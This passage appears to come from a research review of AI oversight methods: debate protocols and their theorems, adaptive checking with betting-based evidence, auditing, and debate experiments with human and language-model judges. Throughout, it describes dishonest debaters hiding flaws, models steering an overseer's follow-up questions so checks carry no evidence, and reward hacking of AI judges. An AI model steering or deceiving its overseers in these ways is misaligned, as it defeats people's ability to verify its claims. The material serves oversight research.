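That reasoning fails if Alice secretly knows the factor, because she could then pick an empty range and collect 0.25 every time. A commenter on the 2025 post raised this case. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

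### Why the argument must not depend on every step

A lying Bob can use the same reply against an honest Alice. Suppose she proves a true claim in 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1% chance for each step. His probabilities are consistent, and on any one step he is only 0.01 away from the truth, so Alice wins very little. From the outside, this debate looks like one in which Alice is hiding a flaw.

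Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε. Whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related,

Pr[the combined answer is wrong] ≤ ρε.

For the proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, because the conclusion can be wrong every time even if each step has only a 1% chance of error. If the claim is that most of 99 published papers support a drug and 66 of them do, 17 papers would have to change sides to reverse the majority. Choosing those 17 at random from the 66 gives each paper the lowest possible chance of being wrong, 17/66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

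The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as co-authors, found the error and fixed it by bounding each subclaim's overall probability of error instead.

With *d* rounds, the corrected theorem promises an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any Bob, provided that she can answer every subclaim and all her splits are ρ-stable. It also promises that for every strategy Alice might use there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

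(the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by computing more. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable. An unstable argument can therefore cost an honest Alice a win, but it does not help a dishonest one.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the reward for honesty is only 1/256, so an Alice who lies on a tenth of the questions loses about 0.0004. Detecting her lies requires an η smaller than that loss. The bound on Bob's work grows with 1/η², which is more than six million even at η = 0.0004. The bound also grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.

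The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities towards the truth. Nobody could do this without knowing the truth, so training would have to find a good Bob some other way. Which Bob is suitable also depends on Alice's strategy. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their guarantee covers the average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a particular one.

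### A protocol that works on every question

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both of these weaknesses. They noticed that stability is the same as a quantity that theorists had already studied, fractional block sensitivity. For a given set of answers, it measures how thinly someone could spread errors over the subclaims and still reverse the conclusion. The new protocol has no probability estimates and no rewards that grow from round to round:

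1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers each one. The combined result must match her answer.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of this split. If it exceeds a limit ρ agreed beforehand, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice splits that subclaim, and they continue for *d* levels.
4. A person checks the last claim. Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

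| Alice's claim about 99 papers | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 are sound | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |
| 50 support the drug, so a majority does | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 do | 6 | 9.2 | at least 10.9% |
| 66 do | 17 | 3.9 | at least 25.8% |
| 99 do | 50 | 2.0 | at least 50.5% |

For the majority claims, Bob picks at random among the papers that Alice lists as supporting the drug. He doesn't need to suspect any of them. If her conclusion is false, he lands on a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ at each level, so a single run exposes a false top-level answer with a probability of at least

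1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

Each run has at least a 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> chance of catching a lie, whatever the question and whatever strategy Alice uses. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching one. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the full tree would contain 970,299 claims for a person to check. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim always wins. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. This should make training easier, since neither debater has to keep adapting to the other.

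The sensitivity condition is looser than the robustness that lets an overseer check a single prover with random spot checks. Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, but a computation with low sensitivity need not be robust. Suppose a claim requires that a laboratory test was valid and that most of 98 papers support the drug, and 66 do. One wrong answer about the test would reverse the conclusion, and uniform random checks would rarely catch it. But the sensitivity is only 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9. Bob checks the test about a fifth of the time and otherwise picks one of the 66 papers. This gives him about a 20% chance of finding a lie, whether it is about the test or about at least 17 papers, the number needed to reverse the majority.

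Bob's questions are adaptive in the strict sense, because his probabilities depend on the answers Alice has just given, but follow-ups can't reduce the number of checks much further. Li and colleagues proved that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the claims at the bottom are different, any checker must ask the human judges on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. This is true even if the checker sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob's help and chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58 questions.

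The limit applies when human judgment is treated as an oracle, which rules out algebraic methods such as sum-check. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could benefit from Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### How many real questions have stable arguments

The limit also means that the new protocol gains nothing in the halving game. Each split in that game has two parts and both must be right, so ρ is 2. After 20 levels the protocol needs on the order of 2<sup>20</sup> runs, about as many as there are steps in the computation, while the halving game itself needs only one run.

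A claim and its denial can also have very different sensitivities. If Alice names one of 500 emails as proof of a bribe, only a wrong answer about that email can reverse her claim, so the sensitivity is 1. If she says that none of the 500 proves a bribe, a wrong answer about any of them can reverse her claim, so the sensitivity is 500. If sensitivity is limited to 4, an honest Alice could prove a bribe but would lose if she truthfully said that no email proved one, unless she found another kind of argument.

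Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments. They hope that the protocol would handle empirical claims that rest on a lot of evidence. For mathematical claims, where every step matters, the debaters could supply proofs that a computer checks. Nobody has shown that most important questions fall into one of these two groups. A software system can fail because of a single line, for example, and computer-checked proofs cover only properties that someone has managed to state formally.

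Barnes praised the theory in her comments on the 2025 post, but she did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, since a judge can avoid being misled by dishonest ones by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She saw more promise in finding out how often obfuscation occurs in practice, and in protocols that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. She added that her own honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on more independent evidence.

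Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that taking majority votes over enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, which its author says no specialist has checked, examines the case where the evidence is not independent. If 11 pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all 11 depend on one assumption that fails 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Checking the pieces one by one would not distinguish these two cases.

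The corrected paper drops the 2025 theorem. Its definition of stability allows errors to be related in any way, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. With ρ = 4 and pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time, the combined answer may be wrong up to 40% of the time.

Human judges can also share a blind spot. Another commenter asked what would happen if people consistently rated gloomy claims as improbable, since Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one they see. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. At best, debate is a faster way to reach the verdict people would reach by checking everything, so it can reproduce their consistent mistakes. Some protocols may withstand certain kinds of bias, but neither protocol described here does.

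### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate and found that it did not lead to truthful reasoning. Both roles started from the same one-billion-parameter model. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger language models replacing the human judge. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory.

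The result is more a warning about training than a test of the theorem, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theorem the estimator is rewarded for the prover's losses. Small models may also be unable to split a question into subclaims that support the answer. In the untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which made its average error look lower than it was.

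Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a better outcome on mathematics tasks. When the researchers trained a single model on a language-model judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The experiment tested whether models exploit a judge and was not designed to test arguments whose flaws neither debater could find.

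In 2025 Irving wrote that the scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too small, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of a theorem and debate whether it uses another specific theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau noted that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in this test.

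## How much evidence an adaptive series of checks provides

In the debate protocols, a second model helps decide which claim a person will check, but the conference organizer has only one model and enough patience for perhaps 20 questions. If all 20 replies match the records, how strongly does that support the claim that the timetable has no conflicts?

The simplest way to measure the evidence from a series of checks is to multiply probabilities. If a false claim gets past each check with probability at most *q*, it gets past *T* checks with probability at most *q*<sup>*T*</sup>. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives this rule for an idealized protocol. But the bound *q* must hold for every check, whatever the model said before it, and the overseer must fix the number of checks in advance. An overseer who asks follow-ups and stops when satisfied may violate both conditions.

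### Steering and stopping

Suppose the timetable has to meet 100 requirements and fails one of them. Checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of exposing the failure, so *q* is 0.99. If the organizer instead follows up only on harmless oddities, that chance is zero, so *q* is 1 and 20 passed checks provide no evidence. Using 0.99 for each check would overstate the evidence.

Statisticians face a milder version of this problem, because a model, unlike a data set, may have an incentive to steer the conclusion. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that analysts propose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results, while the usual guarantees assume that each analysis was chosen beforehand. Even data reserved for a final test become less reliable if an analyst keeps reusing them.

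With an ordinary statistical test, choosing when to stop makes false positives more likely even if the questions never change. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures this with simulated surveys in which respondents choose between political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate affects the choice. The simulation applied an ordinary test with a 5% error rate after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The test reported an effect at some point in about 35% of 1,000 simulated surveys. A test designed for continuous monitoring did so in fewer than 5%.

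### Evidence as a stake in a bet

The protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed in September 2026 allows the overseer to adapt the questions and to stop early:

1. The overseer chooses δ, the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and a maximum number of rounds. The claim and the records stay fixed, and an evidence value starts at 1.
2. Before each question, the overseer sets a false-pass bound, an upper limit on the chance that the check will pass although the claim is false. The bound has to hold given everything that has happened so far and however the model replies.
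3. The overseer asks the question and checks the reply. If the check fails, the overseer rejects the claim.
4. If the check passes, the overseer multiplies the evidence value by one over the false-pass bound.
5. The overseer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The overseer may also ask for clarification. Such questions use up a round and leave the evidence value unchanged.

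The bound also has to allow for human mistakes. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most *q*, and the overseer executes the check correctly with probability at least *c*. The combined bound is

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

which makes the pessimistic assumption that a botched check always passes.

For example, suppose a model claims that the product of two matrices, **A** and **B**, is **C**. The overseer draws a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by **B** and the result by **A**, and compares this with **C** times the same list. For large matrices, this takes much less arithmetic than multiplying **A** by **B**. Let **A** have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and **B** rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model writes 51 instead of 50. The lists (0, 0) and (1, 0) multiply the wrong entry by 0, so the check passes.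 The other two possible lists expose the error, because the overseer gets 50 and 51 with (0, 1), and 93 and 94 with (1, 1).

In general, at least half of all lists expose a wrong product, because changing the digit that multiplies a wrong entry always changes the difference between the two sides. So *q* is ½. If the overseer never errs, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes give 32, above the threshold of 20 for δ = 5%. If the overseer is right 90% of the time, *q̄* is 0.55 and five passes give only 19.9, so the overseer needs a sixth.

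The first theorem concerns false claims. Whatever strategy the model uses,

Pr[the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ] ≤ δ.

The proof treats the evidence value as a gambler's money. The gambler stakes all of it in each round, losing everything if the check fails and multiplying it by 1/*q̄* if the check passes. If the claim is false, the check passes with probability at most *q̄*, so the gambler's money does not grow on average. This is true after every possible conversation, so the gambler gains no advantage by choosing each bet based on earlier ones.

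Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, which happens with probability *p*. The average final holding is then at least *p*/δ. It cannot exceed the initial stake of 1, because every bet was fair or losing, so *p* is at most δ. The averaging step holds for any stopping rule because the gambler's money never falls below zero, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). Jean Ville proved the inequality in 1939 and, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. It implies that a gambler who starts with one unit will rarely win the casino's whole capital.

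An evidence value of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 timetables contain a conflict. At δ = 5%, the organizer may accept 45 of these. If the organizer also accepts 91 of the 100 sound timetables, about a third of the accepted timetables contain a conflict.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the model revises a rejected timetable and submits it again, a new review begins. If it submits twenty faulty versions, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be accepted. Zhang and colleagues do not control this kind of repetition.

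### What a true claim has to survive

The second theorem gives the chance that the overseer accepts a true claim from an honest model. In round *m*, let *a*<sub>*m*</sub> be the least probability that the model gives an adequate reply, and *c*<sub>*m*</sub> the least probability that the overseer checks it correctly. If *K* error-free rounds are enough to reach 1/δ, then

Pr[accept] ≥ *a*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *a*<sub>*K*</sub>*c*<sub>*K*</sub>.

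The proof goes through the review round by round. If every reply is adequate and every check is correct, a true claim passes every round, so the evidence reaches the threshold after *K* rounds. The rounds don't have to be independent, as long as each probability holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

With *a* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, the six matrix checks give a guarantee of only 50%. More reliable checking makes each pass stronger evidence and each round less likely to go wrong. At *c* = 0.99, five checks are enough and the guarantee rises to 90%.

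The limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a false claim passes a correct check at most 20% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per check. A review with 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, these formulas cannot guarantee that a review of any length will meet both limits, so the overseer needs better checks.

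### Reserving some questions for chance

The theorems do not say how to find a false-pass bound for a follow-up question. Zhang and colleagues use a mixture, which they call an anchored construction. In each round, with a probability λ chosen before the round, the overseer asks a reference question, such as a random requirement from the complete list. Otherwise the overseer asks whatever the conversation suggests. If a correctly executed reference check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, the bound for the round is

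*q̄* = 1 − *c*λρ.

This formula assumes that the follow-ups catch nothing. The model can steer the follow-ups, but it cannot affect how often the random questions come up or which requirements they test. It also does not learn whether a given question is random or a follow-up. Every passed check therefore adds the same small amount of evidence, however the overseer chose the question. To count follow-ups as stronger evidence, the overseer would need a separate bound that holds even if the model is trying to mislead.

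### A timetable with 100 requirements

A timetable with ten sessions has 100 requirements. Ten concern availability, one per session, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions must avoid clashes of speaker and of room. In the worst case the timetable violates only one. An organizer who draws a requirement at random and checks it correctly 90% of the time finds the conflict with probability 0.9 × 1/100, so *q̄* is 0.991. For δ = 5% the organizer needs

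ln 20 / (−ln 0.991) ≈ 331.4,

or 332 passed checks. If only half of the questions are random, *q̄* rises to 0.9955 and the organizer needs 665.

The price looks different for an organizer who can ask only 20 questions and mainly wants to find a conflict if there is one. Suppose that a follow-up lands on the conflict one time in ten when the model is not steering the conversation, and never when it is. The chances of finding the conflict are then:

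| Share of questions drawn at random | Passed checks needed to accept | Conflict found within 20 questions, no steering | Conflict found within 20 questions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 332 | 17% | 17% |
| Half | 665 | 64% | 9% |
| A fifth | 1,663 | 78% | 4% |
| None | No number is enough | 85% | 0% |

Follow-ups can find an error much sooner, but if the organizer finds none, the follow-ups don't count as evidence that the timetable is correct. The two middle columns show this tradeoff, and how many checks to choose at random depends on how likely the model is to steer the follow-ups.

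In every row, the organizer cannot accept the timetable after 20 questions. Even if all 20 are random, the evidence value reaches only about 1.2. Under this rule, an organizer limited to 20 questions rejects every timetable, including sound ones.

The other theorem limits what a larger budget can achieve. An organizer who is right 90% of the time has about a 6 in 10 million billion chance of making no mistakes in 332 checks. To guarantee that a sound timetable passes even 80% of the time, the organizer would have to make fewer than one mistake in 1,300 checks, and the model would have to answer perfectly.

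Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the low chance that a single random check finds a fault. If every faulty timetable broke at least ten of the 100 requirements, 32 passed checks would be enough, which is why spot checks of robust computations need far fewer checks. Drawing at random also wastes checks on a list this short, because the organizer keeps drawing requirements already checked. An organizer who made no mistakes could settle the matter by going through all 100 once. One who misses a conflict 10% of the time could go through the list twice, using 200 checks and no follow-ups, and would miss it only 1% of the time if the mistakes on each pass are independent.

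### Follow-ups as evidence against a system

An overseer looking for evidence of a fault can count follow-up checks in full. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting argument in the opposite direction. Its auditor looks for a group of inputs, at least 5% of the total, on which an AI system's accuracy falls below a threshold. In each round the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it and bets that the system will get that case wrong.

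With a threshold of 83%, the auditor might bet on an accuracy of 63%. A wrong answer then multiplies the evidence by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and a right one by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row bring it above 20. If no weak group exists, the bets are fair or losing whichever groups the auditor picks, so the auditor can choose groups on a hunch and stop at any time without invalidating the evidence.

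Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language-model system that extracts facts, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often. It exposed the weakness more often, and from fewer cases, than every auditor with a fixed strategy except one that was given the weak categories in advance. The system had no opportunity to mislead the auditor, because it did not help choose the cases.

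When the auditor finds nothing, the conclusion is much weaker. In tests with a planted fault, the auditors with fixed strategies often passed the faulty system. These passes were correct under the rules of the test, because the auditors' own searches had found no weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists. The organizer's random questions meet this condition, since a long enough series of draws will reach every requirement. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance.

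### One large check or several small ones

Splitting a check into small parts may make each part easier for a person, but it also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches for checking a model's product of two 20×20 matrices. One reviewer multiplies the matrices and compares the result with the model's. Another spends the same total effort on five of the random checks. The target is to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones.

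| Review | Assumed mental load | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 0.010 to 0.014 each | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One full multiplication | 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| One full multiplication, lighter load | 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Doing the full multiplication correctly would expose every error, but the table's model of human reliability gives the reviewer a 6.2% chance of making a mistake. Since a mistake may lead the reviewer to accept a false claim, the full multiplication misses the target. Each of the five random checks is weaker, but a false claim is accepted only if it passes all five. With four checks, up to 6.5% of false claims would be accepted, and a sixth check would lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims below 90%, so five is the only number that works.

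The result reverses in the third row, where halving only the assumed load of the multiplication makes it meet both targets. It then does better than the five checks on true claims and almost as well on false ones. The result changes at a load of about 0.157, and no measurement shows whether a real reviewer's load would be above or below that.

In the model, the chance of executing a check correctly is a factor that grows with effort and expertise, multiplied by

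*e*<sup>−load/*r*</sup>,

where *r* grows with expertise and is about 3.4 here. The five random checks have a combined load of 0.06, less than a third of the load of the multiplication, although they take 11,700 arithmetic operations compared with 15,600. If the load were proportional to the arithmetic, each random check would have a load of 0.03, the guaranteed acceptance of true claims would fall to 88.7%, and the five checks would miss their target too. Zhang and colleagues caution that counting operations does not show how hard a review is for a person, and they call their parameter values illustrative. A more expert reviewer also copes better with the large check, which can remove the advantage of splitting it.

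### Where the reliability figures come from

The false-pass bound for a random requirement or a random list of 0s and 1s follows from the structure of the task, but the human's 90% is an assumption. The theorem requires a minimum that holds in every round and after every conversation, including conversations with a model that gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. An average over many people and tasks does not establish that minimum.

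The figure may not stay constant over hundreds of checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so checking may become less reliable as models become more accurate. In a timetable with one conflict, 99 of the 100 requirements are met, and the organizer may have to compare hundreds of matching entries before reaching the one that doesn't match. Small checks can also be hard, since the judges in Ought's experiment often disagreed about a single step of an argument.

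Measuring reliability takes many trials. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a reviewer that could look up lines in the sources behind a draft. It caught none of the defective drafts without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which covered every line. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed errors when it had not looked up the lines that exposed them. But 20 successes in 20 trials show only that its reliability at correcting exposed errors is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 99% would take 299 successes without a failure.

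An overseer can also estimate the strength of evidence from past cases. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that another program gives to each step of an AI agent's work. From a few hundred labelled examples, it learns to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in failed work than in successful work, and it stops the agent when this ratio is high enough. The method limits how often it stops work that would have succeeded. It needs no analysis of the task, but new cases have to resemble the labelled ones, and a model that adapts to its checker may produce cases that don't.

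The analysis also doesn't show whether conversation helps, because it compares small checks with one large check, and an overseer could run the same small checks on a finished document. The matrix check needs no replies from the model, and the organizer can look up a random requirement without asking anyone. Conversation may help by bringing the relevant records to the organizer or by suggesting where to look, but it also takes time and gives the model a chance to steer the organizer.

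Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these effects. Some participants would check a whole claim at once, others would make small checks using an indexed file of evidence, and others would make the same small checks but request the evidence from the model. All would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of small checks, and comparing the last two would measure the value of requesting evidence from the model. Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people. The paper's simulations use a language model as the overseer and omit the prescribed checks and the evidence threshold.

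## Experiments in which judges question debaters

Some studies of debate let judges question the debaters, or let the debaters answer each other, while others give judges only a finished transcript. These studies come close to the experiment that Zhang and colleagues propose. The difference in results between the two formats has usually been too small to detect, although the halving game suggests it should be large, since Bob can find the false step only by following Alice's answers.

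### Debates about a story

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies with it, one with one-turn debates and one with two-turn debates, using people as debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with stronger debaters, most of them members of New York University's debate team. Besides asking questions, the judges stated after every round how likely they thought each answer was. A judge who ended with probability *p* on the correct answer, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored

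log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The team ran 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4:

| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
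| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges could ask questions in all four settings, so the study measures the effect of adding an opponent, not the effect of questioning. Still, questions achieved little without a skilled opponent. Judges took more rounds with human consultants than with human debaters and were right less often. In every setting except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence at the start, without asking any questions.

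The judges' mistakes suggest that debaters' replies to the judge sometimes matter. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to their reasoning. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and another round might not have helped.

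*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) compared debates with and without questions from the judge. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and produced 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. In the standard version, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge could comment after each round, for example to ask one debater for clarification, and both debaters could see the comment.

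Human judges who read the finished debate transcript chose the right answer 88% of the time, and language-model judges 76%. Their accuracy was 60% and 48% without any help, and 78% and 54% in consultancy. Both versions of debate beat consultancy, but the interactive version was no better than the transcript for either kind of judge. Kenton and colleagues gave this result as their reason for leaving interactive debate out of their own experiments.

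Reading a finished debate worked better than questioning one expert, the consultant. Part of the gap for the language models arose because the judge believed the consultant too easily. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge in this line of work that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions, so a judge that believed it equally often on either side would be right only half the time.

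A small benefit from questions would also be hard to detect. The 250 sessions with human experts in the study by Michael and colleagues were barely enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points (*p* = 0.04). To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 85% to 88%, a study would need about 2,000 judgments with questions and 2,000 without.

### Fewer rounds and other subjects

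Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using 128 questions from each task. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, even though only the consultancy judges could ask questions.

Cutting the number of rounds from three to one made no significant difference in debate or consultancy. In a debate, this cut removes the debaters' replies to each other, and in a consultancy it reduces the judge's opportunities to ask questions. Letting the second debater read the first one's argument before answering in the same round also made no significant difference.

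Another version let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so its questions did not expose the consultant's mistakes. In the matching version of debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the debater who chose first was wrong, but somewhat worse at recognizing when that debater was right.

When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no advantage. Most of the measured benefit of debate in these experiments may therefore come from the debaters passing on facts that the judge lacked.

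In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. No text was withheld from the judges. Across five experiments, 507 people recorded an opinion, saw an exchange and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges did not ask questions.

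Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In the consultancy baseline, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is complicated because the two groups started ten points apart. Some of the debate group's gain could have come from people giving up a false belief and then guessing, which would move accuracy from 41% towards 50%. Even so, the debate group finished about nine points higher than the consultancy group.

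Among language-model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### A critic that speaks once

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what the debaters' replies contribute. In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends the solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then speak in two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic, and the proposer is not made to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The judge always sees the whole problem and the whole solution.

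The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-2). A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. They measured judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for recognizing correct solutions and a score for recognizing wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

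Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The table also shows how often the judge checked the solution itself, among the cases where its verdict was right:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
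| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The first depends partly on the judge's instructions: a simpler prompt improved the consultancy result and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points. On the programming tasks, consultancy still did worse than debate when a second consultant was added, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

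In the three successful pairs, debate reduced judges' approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals the more harmful error in training because they reward a model for faulty reasoning.

The researchers then removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with the solution and the critic's first speech. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems, and the macro-F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable. In the other two pairs, debate did not help with or without rebuttals.

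They also ran a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-122B in which the judge could ask questions between rounds. They found no significant effect on accuracy, so they left questions out of the main experiments.

### When a judge can use a critic

A model is often better at checking answers than at producing them, which might seem enough to make it a useful critic. All five debater models had this advantage, including the two for which debate failed. Elasky and colleagues found that the results instead followed what they call a usable advantage, which has two parts:

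- The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is after reading only the solution.
- The judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarize.

In the three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's speech scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. In the pair judged by Qwen3-4B, the critic scored only 0.7 points higher than the judge, and in the gpt-oss pair it scored slightly lower, so neither critic could help its judge much.

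*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of a critic that succeeded. The task was to build a rooted tree with *n* vertices whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, when all vertices except the root are its children, but the proposer's program ruled out only sums smaller than *n*.

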